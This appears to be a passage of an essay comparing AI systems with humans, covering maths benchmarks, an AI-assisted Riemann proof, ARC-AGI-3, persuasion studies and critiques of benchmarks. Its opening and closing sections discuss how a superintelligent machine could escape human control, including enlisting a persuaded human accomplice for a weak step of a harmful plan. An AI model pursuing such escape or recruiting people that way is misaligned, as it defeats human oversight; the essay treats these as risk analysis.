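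One can also defend the first premise using instrumental intelligence alone. If Anyone Builds It defines a superintelligent machine as one that people could not compete with in any practically important domain. Those domains would include strategy, engineering and persuasion, and a machine with such abilities might be very hard to control even if it never assessed whether its goal was good. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect powerful AIs to hold stubbornly to their goals, because persistence is useful for so many tasks.

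Müller and Cannon's criticism therefore works best against people who infer a loss of control from the word "superintelligence" alone. Others can make the argument without the word by listing the abilities that would let a machine escape control, but they would still have to show that a machine could have all of those abilities and keep a disastrous goal.

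## What the record of current AI systems shows

By the end of 2026, researchers had tested machines for many specific abilities. Each result compares a machine with certain people at a certain task, so it can have a definite meaning even if "smarter than us" does not. The machine's score is usually clear, but researchers often find it harder to say which people they are comparing the machine with, and on what terms.

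### Mathematics

Five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55 per cent on a set of school arithmetic problems and children aged nine to 12 scored 60 per cent, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. The model's result delighted the company's researchers. Tests have since become much harder. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a test that began with 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians, which can take experts weeks to solve.

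In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics test. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent. QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that it then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the test saturated.

Some of the rise may have come from better marking. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) shows that Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, which left 43. But even if the best model of July 2025 had really solved all 12 corrected problems and failed all 7 removed ones, its true score would have been only about 35 per cent.

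Presumably no single mathematician could solve most of the set, and certainly not quickly, so Astra, at 97.6%, is ahead of any individual. It isn't clear by how much, because nobody has measured how people do on the whole set.

Unsolved problems have a clearer baseline, since everyone who has tried them has failed. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, the next day, two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct.

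But a person and a machine did this together. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge admitted that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

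Announcements like this one also leave out the failures. When OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in August, one of its researchers said that it had tried other major problems without success (Zvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids this by testing models on a fixed list of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model worked alone on every problem, with a budget of $300 per problem, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Astra solved two of the problems, or 3 per cent.

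The same model scored 97.6 per cent on one mathematics test and 3 per cent on another. The lower score is arguably more impressive, because it came from solving two problems that nobody had solved before.

Some mathematicians deny that the machines are doing mathematics. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng, who compares the Riemann proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a great achievement that has nothing to do with mountaineering. She has a point if the purpose of a proof is to explain, since nobody yet fully understands this one. Establishing that a theorem is true used to be almost the same job as explaining why, because only someone who followed a proof could check it. Now software can check a proof that nobody fully understands. AI has clearly surpassed earlier mathematicians at establishing that the Riemann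 hypothesis is true, but whether it has also surpassed them at explaining why can't be judged until people have studied the proof.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize foundation, is a set of 135 small games whose players must discover the rules and the aim by trying things. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes trials with 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they saw. The foundation revised or dropped games that proved too hard and kept only those that at least two people had beaten.

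The claim that "humans can solve 100 per cent" is therefore true of people as a group. All 10 players succeeded on one of the 25 public games, but only 2 of 14 did on another. Across all 25 games, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

ARC Prize chose these games because people can solve them, whereas Adamczewski and Bloom chose their problems because people had not solved them. The same machine will tend to look weaker on the first kind of list than on the second. Both lists are fair, but neither is a sample of intellectual tasks in general.

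A score on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on efficiency. ARC Prize counts the actions a player takes on each level and compares the total with the median for people who completed that level. A player who completes every level with the median number of actions scores 100 per cent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main scores for Astra, which differ because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7 per cent. With another, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed, it also kept its earlier reasoning, and it scored 99.9 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the higher score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared that score with an earlier OpenAI model's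 7.8 per cent. The earlier model had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 per cent.

It is less clear how to compare Astra with people than how to compare the two models. People naturally remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the second harness seems closer to their situation, but ARC Prize thinks that a truly general system should manage with the standard one. In a run with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, so it was clearly ahead of the typical person who completes them. With the standard harness it fell short of that benchmark. It is harder to say whether it also fell short of a typical member of the public, because most of the public's attempts failed too, and the 42 per cent measures something different from Astra's score.

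During play, Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to plan changes to two coloured mechanisms. This is modest evidence against Gyula Klima's claim that a machine cannot add new simple words to a language, although Astra built its shorthand from familiar words and numbers.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

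### Persuasion and research

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate money. This comparison is unusually informative because the humans were experts and the donations were real. It doesn't show that the systems had better judgement, though, since a good persuader can persuade people of something false.

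A month later, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished papers to *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, newer models have since appeared, and the authors may not be neutral judges of a rival answer to their own question. But they also knew best what a good answer required, and a test with an answer key leaves out this kind of judgement about what is worth finding.

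| Task | System | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level problems with known answers | Astra | Individual experts | Ahead, by an unknown margin |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Claude and a mathematician | Earlier mathematicians | Ahead, with a rival human proof still unchecked |
| 68 open problems, $300 each | Astra | Everyone who had tried them | Ahead on two, level on the rest |
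| New games, keeping its reasoning | Astra | Median person who completes a level | Ahead on 96% of levels |
| New games, keeping only notes | Astra | The same | Behind overall |
| Persuasion | AI systems | Debate champions and canvassers | Ahead |
| Two research projects | AI agents | The original authors | Behind |

Each comparison is clear enough without any weights, but the comparisons involve several different systems, so they don't show that one machine is ahead in every comparison marked "ahead". The table also gives no evidence of dominance, because of the agents' failures.

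### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect results this uneven. They call an intelligence *familiar* to the extent that it resembles ours and *strange* to the extent that it doesn't. The resemblance can be in what a system does or in how it does it. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's description of current chatbots as "savant systems", which are better than people at some things and worse at others. A strange intelligence can also be uneven within a single field, combining superhuman insights with mistakes that hardly any person would make.

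Researchers can change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet image-labelling software will confidently give it the wrong label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the altered pictures that people cannot see. Critics have concluded from such errors that the programs never learned what the objects were. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions. People reliably fall for those, and nobody takes that as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

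If intelligence has many dimensions, a single absurd mistake shows only that a machine has a blind spot. It could show that the machine was far below us if all minds lay on one line, since no one at our level would make such a mistake. With many dimensions, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle isn't enough reason to dismiss a system, and neither an IQ score nor a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show that it will be good at everything else. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

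Individual errors still matter. A hospital considering software to read X-rays needs to know what it tends to miss, whatever that implies about general intelligence. Calling a machine's intelligence "strange" can also excuse only so many failures. By Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, a machine that failed at most things people asked of it would have little general intelligence. High test scores are some evidence of ability on other tasks, because models' results on different tests tend to rise together, but they are weak evidence about a very different task.

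Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from us. The evidence for this is mixed. ARC Prize expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people to learn a new game, and Astra proved it wrong. A difference in design is a good reason to expect different strengths, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular weakness will last. A machine could work very differently from us and still do better than people at every task on a list.

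### The case against benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith think test scores are poor evidence of general ability. Questions and answers leak into the text that models learn from, the tests contain errors, and companies train their models to score well. They cite Goodhart's law, usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real programming problems. A solution passes if it satisfies the project's own tests. The best systems had scored nearly 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting these scores. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models could also reproduce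 some of the official solutions from memory.

The audit shows that the benchmark's score is unreliable, but it doesn't establish Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion that the benchmark overstated what models could do. Memorised answers raise a score, while tests that reject correct work lower it, and the audit doesn't show which effect was larger. It found about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. If none of these accepted correct solutions, a perfect programmer would have scored only 84 per cent.

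A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that is not available for training. Leading models scored about 23 per cent when it appeared, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder, so leaked answers explain only part of the gap, perhaps a small part. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, mentions a similar drop, from 100 to 39 per cent, on a security test that its makers rebuilt without historical cases, though the rebuilt test may also simply be harder.

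Their criticism of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, is easier to assess. Some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions, and chance moves each rating by about 10 points either way (one standard deviation). The highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average.

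#### Where leaked answers cannot help

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, so leaked answers are an obvious concern. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use, with solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the shared problems and 55 per cent of the withheld ones. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, though the numbers are small and the difference could be chance. Astra's later score allows for only about one failure, so it must have solved nearly all the withheld problems.

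Open problems are an even safer test, because no answer exists to leak. The system may still have drawn useful ideas from its training data. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the mathematician Jonathan Keating says an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker result used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. Mathematicians also build on what they have read, and they still get credit for their proofs.

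Goodhart's law hardly applies here either. A model can learn to please human judges without being right, but an argument that passes Lean's checks is a proof unless the checking software has a fault. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement being proved matches the intended problem. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the statement used for the Riemann hypothesis matched the standard version. The checks also affect what mathematicians are willing to announce. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster, who works on the equations of fluid flow, held back one of his September results because Lean had not finished verifying it.

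Landgrebe and Smith's criticisms therefore don't apply to the best evidence from mathematics. But that evidence doesn't refute their impossibility argument, which is about open-ended conversation and ordinary life. No tool like Lean exists to check whether a reply was tactful or a research question was worth asking, so people still have to judge these things using the kinds of evidence that Landgrebe and Smith distrust.

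### Whether claims about risk need a single scale

Understanding AI reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to Alpöge's announcement by calling the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Treating a proof as a warning assumes that mathematical ability comes with the abilities that would make a machine dangerous. That may be true, particularly if mathematical skill also helps machines to improve AI systems, but the proof alone doesn't show it, for the reasons Chilson and Schwitzgebel give.

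More specific warnings don't need that assumption. Genewein and colleagues mention a system that found and confirmed nearly a thousand weaknesses in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. These weaknesses can give someone with limited access to a computer much greater control over it. A system with that skill could help an attacker as well as a defender. Anyone assessing the danger needs to know how well it finds such weaknesses, who can use it and how quickly people install the repairs, but doesn't need to know its overall intelligence.

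A single scale can mislead. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, all of which must work, and a machine has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at each of four and a 10 per cent chance at the other. Its average of about 81 per cent overstates the danger, because the whole plan would work less than 10 per cent of the time. If a human accomplice could carry out the weak step as reliably as the machine does the others, the chance would rise to 95 per cent. Alpöge's choice of approach is a harmless example of a person helping a machine succeed, and a machine that is good at persuasion might find such help more easily.

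Cost also matters, because a dangerous capability is a greater threat when more people can afford to use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if machines became no more capable.

A scale would be useful for guessing at untested abilities if abilities tend to rise together. Schneider warns against using it as a timetable, because a machine can be far ahead of humans in some respects while still behind in others. People who wait for a machine with roughly human abilities across the board before taking superintelligence seriously may never see one. The claim that a machine could defeat every human attempt to stop it is much broader than a warning about Linux, but people can look for evidence of it in the same way,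 one ability at a time. Whether it is true also depends on how well people have prepared their defences.
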